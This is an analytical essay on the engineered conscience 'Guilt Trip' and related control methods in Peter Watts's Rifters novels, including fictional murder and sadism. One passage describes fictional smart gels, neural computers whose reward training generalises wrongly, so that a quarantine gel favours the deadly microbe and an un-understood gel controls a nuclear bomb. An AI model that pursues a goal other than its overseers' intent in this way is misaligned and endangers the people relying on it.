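# Guilt Trip, the engineered conscience in Peter Watts's Rifters novels

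## The novels and their first engineered minds (Starfish, 1999)

Guilt Trip is a fictional treatment in Peter Watts's Rifters novels. It uses artificial neurotransmitters to stop people with the power to kill millions from using that power against their employers' goals. Watts, born in Calgary in 1958, is a marine biologist turned novelist. SF Encyclopedia's *Watts, Peter* classes the series as hard science fiction, which stays close to known science, and describes its setting as a near future with energy shortages and worsening ecological problems.

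Watts published *Starfish* in 1999, *Maelstrom* in 2001 and *βehemoth* in 2004. His publisher, Tor, split the third novel into *β-Max*, released in July 2004, and *Seppuku*, released that December. (SF Encyclopedia dates *Seppuku* to 2005, but Watts reported in his online diary, *No Moods, Ads, or Cutesy Fucking Icons*, on 13 December 2004 that it was already on the shelves.) In 2007 he rejoined the halves in a free edition and complained in its preface about "Solomonesque book-splitting travesties".

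The story begins three kilometres down in the north-east Pacific, apparently in 2050, judging by the date stamps on one character's reports. A utility called the Grid Authority runs geothermal power stations on the volcanic rifts of the sea floor. It staffs them with rifters, people surgically altered to live and work there. The crew of one station, Beebe, beside the Channer Vent, are found to carry βehemoth, a primitive microbe without DNA. Kirkus Reviews explains that the microbe would destroy all DNA-based life if it reached land. The Authority responds with a secret nuclear strike on the vent. The blast and the tsunami that follows kill millions of people along the coast, many of them in a guarded strip of refugee camps, but the strike fails. Lenie Clarke, a rifter from Beebe, survives because she was far enough from the vent. According to the summary on the free-ebook site Unglue.it,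 she walks 300 miles across the ocean floor and comes ashore carrying the microbe and wanting revenge. North America has fallen by the time the third novel opens, five years later.

Patricia Rowan, a senior executive at the Grid Authority (a "corpse" in the novels' slang), ordered the rifters' recruitment. Ken Lubin is a rifter at Beebe who also survives the strike. Achilles Desjardins works on land for a disaster agency. He traces the microbe back to Channer Vent and notices, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Maelstrom*, that its spread parallels Clarke's route. Both men have Guilt Trip when they enter the story. Alice Jovellanos, a colleague of Desjardins, frees him from it.

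### Killing ten to save a hundred

Desjardins works for the Complex Systems Instability Response Authority, or CSIRA. Its operatives are called 'lawbreakers because they hold back disorder and so, in a sense, bend the Second Law of Thermodynamics. The prologue of *βehemoth* describes the job as Desjardins used to do it. He followed a thousand data feeds at once, with added genes and tailored drugs to sharpen his reflexes and pattern recognition. He shut down epidemics, terrorist attacks and ecological breakdowns before they could spread, which often meant choosing who would die.

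Clarke, thinking about Rowan's record in the same novel, describes the routine of sealing off the infected area, bringing in the aircraft and burning everything. The reasoning is to kill a million to save a billion, or ten to save a hundred, and she follows it down to killing ten to save eleven, where "the principle's the same, even if the profit margin's lower". She isn't exactly objecting, and she knows that the infection she spread has probably killed far more people than Rowan ever did.

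Even if the arithmetic is right, someone still has to give the order, and that is a separate problem. Desjardins can kill millions with a single command. A man who can do that for the greater good can also do it for money, over a grudge, or because he finds he likes it. Choosing a decent person doesn't obviously help, since a decent person may balk at killing the ten. Adding a supervisor doesn't obviously help either, because anyone able to overrule the operative would hold the same power and need the same watching.

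Rowan is an example of relying on a person's own character instead of an engineered conscience. In the prelude to *Maelstrom* she sits at her desk after the strike while flying robots race to find the bodies before typhus and cholera set in. Millions are dead, which she considers "preferable to the alternative", but the thought gives her little comfort. Clarke credits her with never ordering a massacre without facing the harm it did. But that restraint depends on Rowan being the sort of person who faces it. CSIRA has thousands of operatives and wants a better guarantee than their character, so it uses Guilt Trip.

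### How the Grid Authority made its rifters

At the start of *Starfish*, the Authority has a milder staffing problem. It needs people who can maintain machinery in total darkness, under three hundred atmospheres, without breaking down mentally, and it doesn't yet know what sort of person can do this. As an experiment, it sends Clarke down to Beebe with Jeanette Ballard and hides cameras behind the station's many mirrors to see which of them breaks down.

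Ballard is capable, friendly and used to success. Clarke is withdrawn and passive, and remembers years of rape and beatings by her father. Ballard works out, and tells Clarke, that the recruiters who tested them for tolerance of confinement, isolation and chronic danger almost certainly knew what kind of life produces it. A brain under stress releases beta-endorphins and other opioids, and Ballard suggests that a child who gets them often enough comes to depend on them and, as an adult, looks for danger to supply them. Clarke finds the theory glib. She takes to drifting about the sea floor for hours with her lamp off, but Ballard ends up smashing a mirror and screaming at the lens behind it, and then goes home.

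From then on the Authority recruits the damaged. The crew that joins Clarke includes Mike Brander, who has tried to kill himself, and Gerry Fischer, a child molester who takes the post to escape his sentence. Lubin is already there, transferred from another station after he put his partner in hospital. When a crewmate asks what one has to have done to qualify, Clarke corrects her, saying that what counts is "how much you've survived". Yves Scanlon, the psychologist who prepares the recruits, tells Fischer he is "pre-adapted". In private, Scanlon thinks of the process as a recipe in which one beats some children, simmers them for two or three decades, skims off the outright psychotics, and serves the rest with dopamine. He considers those who remain "bent, not broken", and able to fit into places where ordinary people don't.

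Fischer was altered and trained as well as selected. Surgeons replaced one of his lungs with machinery that draws oxygen from seawater, and a tame virus gave him the enzymes of a deep-sea fish. At night, after an injection, a machine beside his bed fed him dreams he could never quite recall. When he studied plate tectonics or physiology in the mornings, the material seemed strangely familiar, as if he had learned it years before and forgotten it.

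That detail of the training programme looks more sinister in light of the third novel, where Clarke reflects that the people who recruited the rifters also rewrote their memories and motives. Years later she still can't tell which parts of her childhood happened and which were inserted. According to Kirkus Reviews, she already suspects in the first book that the purpose is to damage the crew so that they won't want to leave. Ballard was therefore right about the link between injury and endurance but possibly wrong about where the injury came from, since the recruiters had inflicted at least some of the damage they seemed to be selecting for.

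This benefited the employers for a while. Building the stations fully automatic from the start would have delayed the whole programme, and the customers were not prepared to wait. Rifters could begin at once, at a site with some eleven thousand megawatts of generating equipment, and Scanlon estimates that it will take about five years before machines can replace them. They ignore the timetable, the safety rules and the artificial daylight, yet Scanlon has to report that the short-handed crew gets the necessary jobs done on time. When Brander breaks Fischer's cheekbone, the doctor on the remote link offers to bring Fischer up. He declines, which doesn't surprise her because she has heard that answer fairly often lately.

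Her remark should have worried someone. The plan assumed that people would be glad to leave the bottom of the sea when their contracts ended, and Scanlon admits to himself that the possibility of addiction "never even came up". But the Authority had chosen and adjusted people to feel at home in a place that others can't bear, and it had no way to make them stop. Fischer stops coming indoors, eats whatever he can catch, and begins to lose the ability to speak.

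Karl Acton, who arrives to replace him, goes further. The rifters' implants release drugs that keep their nerves from misfiring under pressure, and Acton opens his own chest and turns the dose down. He finds that he can then sense what the others feel when he is outside the station. He lowers the dose too far and can no longer live indoors, but before he disappears he urges the others to make a smaller cut of five or ten per cent. Four of them make it work, while Lubin tries it and stays "dark", as the others put it. The crew now has an ability that its employers didn't design and don't know about. Scanlon, who thinks of the rifters as machines in need of a tune-up, comes down to observe them. When he tells Clarke he will stay a week or two to check that things are running smoothly, she says flatly that he is lying.

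Acton also points out that a handful of people with every reason to hate the Authority could black out the coast from northern British Columbia to Portland, which nobody on land seems to have considered. He warns Clarke that her hatred only builds up because she never lashes out, and that she would be unstoppable if anything ever activated her, as the Authority's bomb later does.

### The smart gels

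The rifters' intended successors are smart gels, which are computers made of cultured neurons. A gel looks like a slab of greyish goo in a shallow box, embedded with strips of semiconductor, and the characters call it head cheese. Early in *Starfish* the Authority installs one in the airship that ferries crews out to Beebe, and the human pilot, Ray Stericker, spends a week supervising his replacement before he leaves. When a friend wonders how anyone programs a gel, Stericker replies that nobody does. "You teach it," he says. The gel learns by positive reinforcement, as a baby does.

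Gels are good at landing in cluttered spaces, where conventional autopilots are very bad. They also guard the Net, the novels' badly infected internet. No two gels have the same internal structure, so viruses have great difficulty infecting them, and infections on the Net fall by fifteen per cent in six months. The same variation presumably makes gels hard for their owners to understand, since what an engineer learns by taking one apart may not be true of the next.

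Over breakfast, Scanlon half listens to a news report that a court has acquitted a religious fundamentalist of murder for destroying a gel at a science museum. Expert witnesses, one of them a gel, testified that gels lack the midbrain structures needed for pain, fear or any wish to survive. The defence concluded that since gels don't care whether they live or die, no one else should either. When the rifters startle a gel-driven mining machine on the sea floor, they pick up its reaction with their new sense. Clarke can't call it happy or unhappy. The closest description she finds is surprise, a feeling of divergence from what was expected.

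The lawyer was arguing about rights, but his point also implies that gels are hard to control, because nobody can frighten or bribe a mind that wants nothing for itself. Its owners can rely only on training, and the trainer rewards a gel for doing the right thing without seeing which rule it followed. As long as the job stays the same, he has no reason to ask.

In the novels, a gel trained for one job is given another. The only account to hand of how this goes wrong is on TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, so the details deserve some caution. By that account, the gel in charge of the quarantine against βehemoth had previously worked as a filter on the Net, where its trainers taught it to keep out the self-evolving programs that infest it. Those programs are complex, so the gel learned to reject complexity. βehemoth is an archaic, simple organism, and the living world it threatens is far more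 complex, so a gel with that history would be inclined to favour the microbe. It would still be doing what its trainers had always rewarded, but in a situation they had never thought to check. According to Kirkus Reviews, the Authority has also left a gel that nobody there understands in control of the nuclear bomb at Channer.

The Authority controlled both the rifters and the gels indirectly. It gave the rifters a past and trained the gels with rewards, expecting the right conduct to follow. This worked until the crew didn't want to go home and the filter had to look after a planet. *Starfish* also briefly mentions more direct methods. Fischer goes to the sea floor because the alternative is "a governor in his head" for life. Scanlon, annoyed that the rifters won't keep to a twenty-four-hour day, suggests rewiring the hypothalamus, which he recommends as "virtually impossible to subvert".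 Guilt Trip, in the second novel, is a similarly direct method, applied to people with far more power than Fischer. It acts on the decision to disobey at the moment a person makes it, rather than trying to keep him from ever wanting to disobey.

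## How Guilt Trip works and how it can be gamed (Maelstrom, 2001)

Guilt Trip has to work inside the brain because it stops a decision at the moment someone makes it. Watts borrowed the idea from parasites that change how their hosts behave, and he writes in the notes at the end of *βehemoth* that Guilt Trip "took its lead largely from the genes" of such creatures. When *Maelstrom* came out, nobody knew how the parasites did this, though some biologists suspected that they interfered with neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Watts adopted that guess, and in the later notes he reports with some relief that at least one parasite does disturb its host's serotonin-producing neurons. In the acknowledgements to *Maelstrom*, he thanks Isaac Szpindel, a neurologist who also writes science fiction, for help with "the chemistry of guilt".

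Guilt Trip reflects Watts's view that personality is biochemistry. In the novels, false memories of abuse alter a rifter's brain as much as real ones would. If false memories can do that, it isn't a big step to suppose that an engineer could build a conscience directly out of chemicals, without a childhood to form it.

### From the parasite to the seizure

The prelude of *βehemoth* describes Guilt Trip as a set of artificial neurotransmitters whose names Desjardins never bothered to learn. He has no reason to notice them as long as he does his job. If he tries to misuse his power, they cause "the mother of all grand mal attacks". Grand mal is an old term for a seizure with loss of consciousness and convulsions, so he couldn't finish giving an order.

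Watts doesn't explain how the parasite genes lead to the neurotransmitters. Presumably the designers adapted the genes to make the chemicals inside the body, which would maintain a supply that a single dose couldn't. TV Tropes' *Rifters Trilogy* page describes Guilt Trip as a drug in some entries and in others as a virus that can spread through bodily fluids. A virus would fit the genetic version, but the prelude mentions only the neurotransmitters.

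The threat of prison or execution deters only people who expect to be caught and who mind the penalty, whereas a seizure also stops a man who doesn't care what happens to him. The seizure must come between the decision and the command, because if Desjardins collapsed a minute after sending a lethal command, it would be too late to stop it. This timing fits the prelude's wording that any "attempt" at misuse sets off the seizure.

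According to TV Tropes, CSIRA trusts Guilt Trip so completely that its senior 'lawbreakers' work without any serious surveillance, on the assumption that they would never break a rule. Guilt Trip is therefore the only check on Desjardins, and if it failed, his colleagues might be slow to find out.

### What sets it off

According to the prelude, misuse of power triggers the attack, but misuse is a judgement. A chemical in the brain can't detect an outbreak directly, so it can only respond to something else in the brain.

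Suppose Desjardins receives a report of a lethal infection in a city block where a thousand people live, and he can order the block sealed and burned. In one version the infection is real, burning the block will save far more than a thousand people, and he gives the order for that reason. In another the block is healthy, he knows it, and a developer is paying him to clear the land. In the last version the block is healthy but a faulty sensor has convinced him that it isn't. He sends the same command each time and the same thousand people die. Whether he has a seizure depends on what the trigger responds to:

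| Why he gives the order | If the killing itself is the trigger | If bad consequences are the trigger | If his own sense of doing wrong is the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | Seizure | No seizure | No seizure |
| Private gain | Seizure | Seizure | Seizure |
| Sincere error | Seizure | Seizure | No seizure |

The trigger must be Desjardins's own sense of doing wrong. It can't be killing, because his job routinely required it and he was CSIRA's best operative, nor can it be consequences, because they come after the attempt and happen somewhere else. One TV Tropes entry says much the same, that the carrier can't do anything he would consider bad and so feel guilty about. Spartacus, the agent Jovellanos uses to disable Guilt Trip, also disables ordinary guilt, which would be an odd coincidence if the two had nothing in common.

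Another entry on the same wiki describes Guilt Trip as a programmed set of acceptable behaviours, which sounds more like a list of banned acts. It is hard to see how such a list could work, because Desjardins could give the same order honestly or for a bribe, and only he would know which.

Guilt Trip's trigger has to be narrower than guilt, something like the knowledge that one is betraying the ends one is supposed to serve. Most decent people would feel terrible about burning a thousand people alive, even if they were certain it was necessary. If any pang of guilt caused a seizure, the drug would disable the most conscientious operatives in the middle of an epidemic and leave the callous ones working. Desjardins can be sorry about the thousand deaths without believing that he has betrayed anyone. The narrower trigger is an inference from how the drug behaves, but CSIRA couldn't use the drug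 if that inference were false.

TV Tropes also says that the carrier can't "even contemplate" doing wrong, which looks too strong, because a 'lawbreaker has to imagine sabotage to prevent it. Desjardins's private life is another reason to doubt the claim. He has been a sexual sadist since boyhood, and by the wiki's own account he used to satisfy the urge in realistic simulations, apparently without convulsions. He also built up mental blocks and a nice-guy manner to suppress it. When an enthusiastic masochist asked him to be rough with her in bed, he couldn't perform, then asked whether she had ever had therapy for her problem, and she left in disgust.

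Ordinary shame explains that episode well enough without Guilt Trip, since she was willing and he had no seizure. The episode suggests that the drug governed what Desjardins did with CSIRA's power but didn't affect his desires. He kept those in check himself, with a conscience he had been born with or had patched together.

The version with the faulty sensor shows the design's weak point. Anyone who controls what Desjardins believes also controls what he is able to do, so a person who wanted a healthy block burned could use forged data instead of bribing him or tampering with his brain. Desjardins could also deceive himself. If he has wanted that block gone for years, he may read an ambiguous test as positive, and if he honestly believes his reading, he can send the command. Intelligence doesn't prevent this and may make it worse, because a clever operative can find better reasons for believing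 what he wants to.

A person who never feels guilt might be immune to Guilt Trip from the start, because the drug would have nothing to act on, but the novels' notes don't settle the point. Watts, who took his details about sociopaths largely from the psychologist Robert Hare, says in those notes that neither Lubin nor Desjardins is a sociopath in the classic sense.

People in the novels seem to have expected more of the drug than this. Desjardins remembers a thirty-minute war at Rio as "the war that Guilt Trip should have rendered impossible". Whatever caused that war, the expectation was too optimistic, because two operatives on opposite sides could each believe that the greater good required a strike on the other, and neither would feel any effect from the drug.

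### Absolution, and the difference between relief and reward

The novels have a second drug, Absolution, which relieves guilt. TV Tropes explains the pair with a case much like the one above, in which someone has to burn a city block to keep a contagion from spreading through a country. Guilt Trip compels him to do it, even if he doesn't want to kill the people there, and Absolution then spares him the remorse. (Elsewhere the same page says that Absolution cost Lubin his conscience, apparently confusing it with Spartacus.)

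"Compels" needs some qualification, because a seizure can stop a man from acting but can't make him act. If Desjardins holds back the order to burn the block out of pity, knowing that he is failing in his duty, the drug might well make him collapse, but somebody else would still have to burn it. At most, Guilt Trip could make obedience the only course he can follow without collapsing. The prelude hints at a more active effect when it says that others injected the purity of his motives along with the rightness of his actions. Perhaps some of the neurotransmitters make him want to do his duty, but the passage describes only the seizure in any detail.

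Guilt Trip depends on the operative recognising wrongdoing before he acts, while Absolution dulls his guilt afterwards. If he took Absolution first, and it dulled the recognition as well as the distress, he might be able to do whatever he liked. Nothing shows that anyone in the novels tries this, but CSIRA would have to time its staff's doses of the two drugs carefully. When the Village Voice reported in 2003 on research towards a real "anti-remorse pill", Watts protested in his notes that Absolution "was supposed to be ironic".

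Neither drug makes anyone enjoy the work. That would take a further kind of control, pleasure in the permitted act. Psychologists define a reward as something a person wants or likes that follows an act and makes him more likely to repeat it, and of these kinds of control only pleasure strictly counts as one. The smart gels learn their jobs through reward. A seizure is closer to a punishment, and an operative who never rebels never experiences one. Absolution takes away something unpleasant, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. It may make the next order easier to give, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to look for an occasion to give one.

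Two 'lawbreakers with Guilt Trip might be working a quiet night shift. One hates burning city blocks and takes Absolution when he has to, so he is glad that nothing is happening. The other enjoys it, so he is hoping for an outbreak. If a real one comes, he can order the burning without any risk of a seizure, because the order is correct. CSIRA couldn't tell the two men apart by their orders, at least at first, but the difference would show in how hard each had tried to make the order unnecessary.

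### Whose greater good

The neurotransmitters don't contain a definition of the greater good, so someone has to supply one. In the prelude these people are "others with fewer qualms", and Desjardins doesn't seem curious about them. Clarke is less forgiving of the people who refitted the rifters' consciences. When she thinks about why Lubin distrusts Rowan, she describes the purpose of that work as "some indefinable, indefensible greater good".

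The prelude describes the job as ending some lives to spare others that are "more numerous or more valuable". Lives can be counted without anyone's opinion, but "more valuable" could justify almost any choice. Somebody has to decide that an engineer is worth more than a refugee, or a city more than a camp, and a 'lawbreaker who has accepted that ranking can act on it without feeling disloyal. Watts remarks in his notes that the novel's speculation about sociopathy being an advantage in corporate life may not be far wrong. If so, the people who choose the ends may be the least fit to do so, and 'lawbreakers on Guilt Trip would carry out their choices as faithfully as anyone else's.

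Desjardins found this arrangement restful. *βehemoth* opens with the idea that people who lose their eyes or limbs have them again in their dreams. Years after Jovellanos freed him, Desjardins likewise dreams that he has a conscience. The dreams that tempt him most are about slavery rather than power. "It was such a comfort, to be so utterly blameless," he thinks, and in the dream he wants to be enslaved again.

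He could kill a great many people in a day's work and still sleep well, because he believed he was incapable of doing it for a bad reason. He reasoned that a wrong order would have given him a seizure, so any order that hadn't must be right. This argument is poor because, given how the trigger works, the lack of a seizure shows only that he believed he was doing right, which he already knew. He would have slept just as well after burning the healthy block because of a faulty sensor.

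The comfort also depends on shifting the blame. If other people put Desjardins's motives into him, then anything wrong with those motives is their fault, and he is free to concentrate on the thousand data feeds. Clarke sees Rowan as someone who gave terrible orders and had to face the consequences, whereas Desjardins gave such orders without having to face anything. Guilt Trip kept him honest, but it also spared him the sleepless nights in which a person might begin to wonder whether he is working for the right people.

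### Lubin's rule

Ken Lubin has a background in espionage. TV Tropes describes his conditioning as a more extreme variation of Guilt Trip, in which he kills anyone he believes has found him out. A seizure can't be what makes this conditioning work, because it has to push Lubin to kill, whereas Guilt Trip holds Desjardins back from certain acts.

Lubin's rule also depends on belief, but his conditioning makes him commit murder if he is wrong about a stranger who glanced at him twice, whereas the drug only fails to stop Desjardins if he is wrong about an outbreak. Lubin's employers presumably preferred a few dead strangers to one leaked secret.

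According to one unconfirmed account of Lubin's past, he came to like the killing, began to leave small security breaches so that someone would find him out and he would have to kill them, and finally went to the sea floor to get away from the habit. A rule like his makes such behaviour possible.

The rule covers what the agent must do if someone discovers him, but not how hard he must try to avoid discovery, because its designers assumed that a professional would take care of that. Suppose a careful agent slips up twice a year and kills two people. If he begins to enjoy the killing and slips up six times a year, he kills six. No secret gets out in either year, so his record is perfect if his employers count only leaks. He has obeyed the rule every time, but four of the six people would not have died if he had stayed careful.

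The rule was meant to protect secrets with as little killing as necessary. In the bad year, Lubin puts secrets at risk so that he can kill. Each murder by itself follows the rule. The fault lies in the unlocked door or careless remark a week earlier, which the rule doesn't cover.

Guilt Trip ought to cover them, if he has it as well. An agent who deliberately leaves a door unlocked knows that he is betraying his employers, and that knowledge should bring on a seizure. To leave it unlocked without one, he would have to be tired, hurried, or a little less thorough than he used to be, and avoid asking himself why. Desjardins could misread an ambiguous test in the same way.

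On this reading, the sea floor would be a sensible place for such a man to go. He couldn't remove the conditioning or trust himself to be careful, since his carelessness was the problem. He could only go somewhere with very few people and hope that none of them found anything out.

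## How the conditioning is broken, and what two freed men do (2001–2004)

Guilt Trip fails because Alice Jovellanos, who works inside CSIRA, decides that it is wrong. She belongs to a loose political group that wants to free every 'lawbreaker on the planet. She starts with her friend and colleague Achilles Desjardins, secretly infecting him with Spartacus during the hunt for Lenie Clarke. She then confesses and sends him a letter explaining herself, which he rereads a hundred times. The third novel quotes the letter at length and includes a later conversation in which she goes much further.

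### Jovellanos's case against guilt

Desjardins insists that he makes life-and-death decisions all day, but she replies in the letter that free will isn't just a complicated algorithm for him to follow. She suspects he likes the arrangement because he never has to take responsibility for decisions he doesn't really make. She thinks he doesn't need the drug, since "maybe a decent, honest human being is his own safeguard".

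She didn't ask him first because she thought Guilt Trip would determine his answer. His conditioning might also have forced him to report her, and she wanted his mind clear for the fight against βehemoth. She was also in love with him, which may have made her act sooner.

Even if a conditioned man's refusal doesn't count, that doesn't mean he would have agreed. A surgeon with an unconscious patient tries to work out what the patient would have wanted. Desjardins had been afraid since childhood of what he might do without restraint, and he had good reasons for refusing that had nothing to do with the Trip. Jovellanos didn't know about them because he had hidden them from her. He couldn't properly consent afterwards either, because by then Spartacus was changing the mind he would need to make that decision. "You stole my conscience," he tells her. "How am I supposed to choose?"

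She answers that he should choose with his mind. He has noticed by now that his ordinary guilt is fading along with the artificial kind, and he says he had hoped this was an accident. But her group means to free people from conscience altogether. She says this won't make them psychopaths, because they will still have feelings, plan ahead and control their impulses.

She tries to persuade him with the trolley problem, a standard puzzle in ethics. Six people are on a runaway train heading for a cliff, and the only way to save them is to switch the train to a track where it will kill one person. Desjardins would switch it. In the second version, the only way to stop the train is to push somebody in front of it, and he would do that too, without hesitating. She says most people wouldn't, although the same number live and die. She blames the brain's emotional centres, which she thinks make people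 slower to decide and more often wrong. In her view, guilt was useful a few million years ago but has been a nuisance since humans came to dominate their environment.

Watts concedes in his notes that Jovellanos's arguments "may be simplistic", since the prefrontal cortex seems to play some part in moral decisions, and he calls her a bit of a zealot. The story suggests more serious objections. The puzzle is about a person who already wants to save the six. Intelligence can help him work out how, but it can't make him want to, and Jovellanos never explains what will motivate him once guilt is gone. Her two arguments also conflict, because in the letter she trusts Desjardins for his decency, while in the conversation she defends removing something that may have kept him decent.

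Jovellanos is probably the best evidence for her own view. She infected herself before her promotion, so Guilt Trip never affected her, and she should have lost her ordinary guilt as well. Yet she is affectionate, easily hurt and anxious to be forgiven. But she is also prepared to rewire thousands of the most powerful people on Earth without asking any of them, and some guilt might have made her hesitate.

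### How Spartacus works

In the novels, guilt consists of transmitters that attach to receptors in the frontal lobes, which a person experiences as conscience. Jovellanos explains in her letter that the guiltier a 'lawbreaker feels, the more Guilt Trip his brain receives. The drug binds to the guilt transmitters and changes their shape, and the altered molecules clog the pathways that control movement, so he can't act. She describes paralysis, though the novel's prelude describes a seizure. Since the dose rises with the guilt, Guilt Trip may not need a trigger narrower than guilt after all. An operative could regret a necessary killing and still order it, freezing only when he felt guilty enough.

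Spartacus is a chemical imitation of guilt. It is similar enough to bind to Guilt Trip and fit the same receptors as real guilt, but its overall shape is slightly different, so it has no effect once bound. Because it also breaks down more slowly than real guilt, it builds up in the brain until it occupies nearly all the binding sites.

The body still makes both guilt and Guilt Trip, so tests for either look normal. But real guilt needs the same receptors as Guilt Trip, and those are occupied, so neither can take effect. CSIRA had used each man's own guilt to trigger the drug, and Jovellanos's group disabled that trigger. A treatment that removed Guilt Trip and left the receptors alone might have freed Desjardins without destroying his conscience. He believes he would then have managed by falling back on ordinary shame, even out of a job and facing charges.

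Ken Lubin sees the danger early. Still under his own conditioning, he is trying to kill Clarke when Desjardins deserts his post to protect her. Lubin intercepts him, and Desjardins ends up tied to a chair in a dark room, with half the bones in his face broken by someone other than Lubin. Lubin asks him what Spartacus does to "baseline guilt" and points out that Jovellanos's friends are turning a few thousand people who control the world's kill switches into sociopaths. Spartacus also frees Lubin, who most likely caught it from the bleeding Desjardins.

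The effects come in stages. At first both men feel more guilt than before, because they can no longer rely on Guilt Trip for hard decisions and their own consciences still work. During these few weeks Desjardins tries to rescue Clarke and doesn't turn Jovellanos in. He even feels a pang when he hurts Jovellanos's feelings, and is grateful for it. This period is the only fair test of her theory, and the results are fairly good. But Desjardins still feels some guilt, so the results support her letter and not her later speech.

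### Desjardins off the leash

Desjardins is a sexual sadist, and the urge is much older than his conditioning. As a small boy he injured his younger sister in a dangerous game and discovered that he liked having hurt her. His parents caught him at once because both children had implants that signalled an injury, and afterwards small flying cameras followed him even to the bathroom. He concluded that he was wicked and must never give in to the urge, and he developed a lifelong respect for surveillance.

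So both guilt and the fear of being watched held him back. In 2046, when he refused the woman who asked him to hurt her, he hadn't yet received Guilt Trip. CSIRA was still checking his background, and he thought she might be a test. He decided he could never be sure he was safe and would have to stay under cover for the rest of his life. Years later, he tells Clarke that he joined the agency to make up for being a monster.

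After his promotion, nobody at the agency watches him any more, and he can afford a flat in a building whose security system keeps no record of visitors. Spartacus has removed his guilt, so nothing now stops him from harming the people he invites home. He buys plastic sheeting and a portable incinerator, barely admitting to himself what they are for. Then he lets Jovellanos believe that he has forgiven her, and invites her over.

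That evening she tells him she would know if he were a killer, because she has never heard of a monster who respected women too much to sleep with them. She has mistaken precautions he took out of fear for good character. While he argues with himself in the bathroom, she goes into the bedroom and finds the simulation in which he has been torturing a copy of her. He wants technical details and the names of her friends, since every other 'lawbreaker they free will be a rival. TV Tropes states that he tortures and kills her. He later remarks that she helped him alter βehemoth, so he must have kept her alive for a while.

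Just before he comes out of the bathroom, he tells himself that nature programmed him one way, CSIRA another and Jovellanos a third, so whatever happens next is her fault. She had written that he would no longer be able to blame "some stupid longchain molecule" for his choices. Blaming her gives him much the same comfort that Guilt Trip used to. He had an early version of that comfort at thirteen, when a therapy program blamed his urges on a faulty switch in the brain, but it did little harm then because he still loathed himself.

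Five years later, Desjardins lives almost alone in CSIRA's sixty-five-storey tower in Sudbury, Ontario, and more or less controls what is left of North America. Officially he is still an employee who minimises damage, and he describes himself as a lighthouse keeper. He does repel attacks and destroy microbes, which is presumably why nobody looks closer. One morning on the roof, he steps over the body of a woman he has killed. In case his luck runs out, he plans to take refuge in Atlantis, the deep-sea station where the executives and the surviving rifters live. To clear it for himself, he has been cutting its communications and infecting its inhabitants with a new strain of βehemoth. Clarke and Lubin ask him to find out who is hunting them.

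In late 2004, Watts responded in *No Moods, Ads, or Cutesy Fucking Icons* to the complaint that this material is "utterly repellent". He compares a man who kills a woman or two every month, evidently Desjardins, with the average multinational, which he says causes more death than all the serial killers who ever lived. The comparison doesn't make the murders less serious, but it fits the story uncomfortably well, because Guilt Trip would probably have prevented all of them yet never stopped Desjardins from burning a city block.

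### Rio

The prelude gives the Rio war only one line, but its effects are easier to see in the Sudbury tower. Thousands of conditioned operatives worked there before the war, and afterwards there is "pretty much just" Desjardins. When Clarke arrives by helicopter years later, she sees a burnt hole across ten or more floors of the north face and recognises it as unrepaired damage from Rio.

Sincere operatives on opposite sides could have fought each other even under Guilt Trip, but it is more likely that Spartacus had reached other 'lawbreakers. Jovellanos's friends intended to free all of them, and Desjardins had expected competitors as powerful and unrestrained as himself. The fighting also wrecked part of CSIRA's own building, which looks more like one operative turning on another than a battle between ordinary armies.

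CSIRA had made itself vulnerable by relying on one safeguard. It still ran background checks on its senior staff, but everyone regarded them as a formality, since a serial killer on Guilt Trip would serve the greater good as faithfully as anybody else. Suppose a serious check would have caught nine in ten dangerous recruits. The check would seem unnecessary while the drug worked, but if the drug then failed, the agency would have ten times as many dangerous staff as it would have had with the check.

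The operatives also all had the same drug, so anything that defeated it in one could defeat it in the others. Smart gels don't have this weakness because each one is different inside. And since operatives freed by Spartacus still pass the tests, CSIRA could have lost control of many of them before noticing.

### Lubin's new rule

Lubin spends the same five years on the sea floor with Clarke, and for most of that time he behaves surprisingly well. After the rifters win a first war against the executives in Atlantis, he removes the explosives that had kept the losers obedient, by which time most people have forgotten them. Clarke believes he has given himself a "new leash" of rules. Their wording has to be guessed from his actions, but he seems to let himself kill only when a threat would justify it.

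In the chapter "Without Sin", a disease is spreading among the rifters, and many of them suspect the executives. Lubin wants evidence and sends for a sample that should settle the matter within hours. Meanwhile he plans an attack. He hides it from Clarke because he thinks guilt has impaired her judgement, but confides in Grace Nolan, a rifter who hates the executives and is good at stirring people up. When Clarke objects that innocent people will be hurt, he says that is not his problem and describes his purpose as "minimizing risk".

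The executives strike first, and Lubin retaliates by blowing up a residential wing just after one of his fighters confirms over the communications link that there are children inside. The detonation signal also sets off a stray charge on the rifters' own hospital. The new strain turns out to be Desjardins's work, so Lubin has followed his rule against the wrong enemy.

Clarke keeps changing her mind about what Lubin is. He meets only one of the usual criteria for a sociopath, the missing conscience, and she wonders whether that matters much when people with a conscience do terrible things anyway. His rule, which permits killing under threat, could be habit. His old conditioning taught him to treat a threat as a reason to kill, and he may have kept the routine after losing the chemistry. The rule could also be an excuse. If he once left small security breaches so that he would have to kill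 somebody, he could now find or provoke a threat for the same purpose.

But habit doesn't explain why Lubin took down the explosives, and a man looking for an excuse would have left them. He does seem to govern himself to some extent. He had gone to the sea floor because he knew what he was like, whereas Desjardins had counted on guilt and the possibility that somebody was watching. But Lubin lived among little more than a thousand people and Desjardins had power over a continent, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the men themselves. Lubin's rule also covers only when he may kill, and gives no weight to the lives of the children in that wing.

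### The last bluff

Lubin and Clarke go to Sudbury to stop Desjardins. Lubin arrives blind and badly mauled by guard dogs. Desjardins shows them weapons aimed at Atlantis and offers to spare it if Lubin calls off whatever reinforcements are coming. Clarke decides that a few people she loves can't outweigh everyone he is killing, and she charges at him. She half hopes he won't dare to fire, but he does, and destroys Atlantis.

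This is a pushing case much like the one Jovellanos described. Her theory predicts that guilt will prevent people from making the trade, but Clarke, who feels more guilt than anyone else in the book, is the one who makes it. Desjardins remarks that he had thought her "way too human to be so rational".

He then makes a larger threat, that if his heart stops, satellites, chemical weapons and biological weapons will all go off and kill billions. Clarke, lying paralysed on the floor, realises with horror that this won't deter Lubin. It may even tempt him, because he enjoys killing and the threat offers him a justified murder along with billions of other deaths. Lubin says he doesn't care, leaps over the console and kills him, and none of the threatened attacks follow.

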